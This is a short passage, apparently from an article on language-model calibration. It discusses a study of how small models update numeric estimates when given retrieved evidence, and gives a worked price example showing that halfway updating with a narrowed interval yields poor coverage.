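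The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so a leading assistant may do better. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, a scale too coarse to show an update of a few percentage points, which may have made them look more conservative than they were. Yuan and colleagues' other measure, based on token probabilities, gave similarly poor results.

Conservative updating would be especially damaging for a retrieved number. Suppose the model remembers $100 and finds a three-week-old price of $130, but moves its estimate only about halfway, to $114. If it also narrows its interval to suit the retrieved price's age, the interval runs from $105 to $123 and contains the current price only 14% of the time. The model would do better to calculate its interval around the retrieved price, unless it has a reason to doubt the source.
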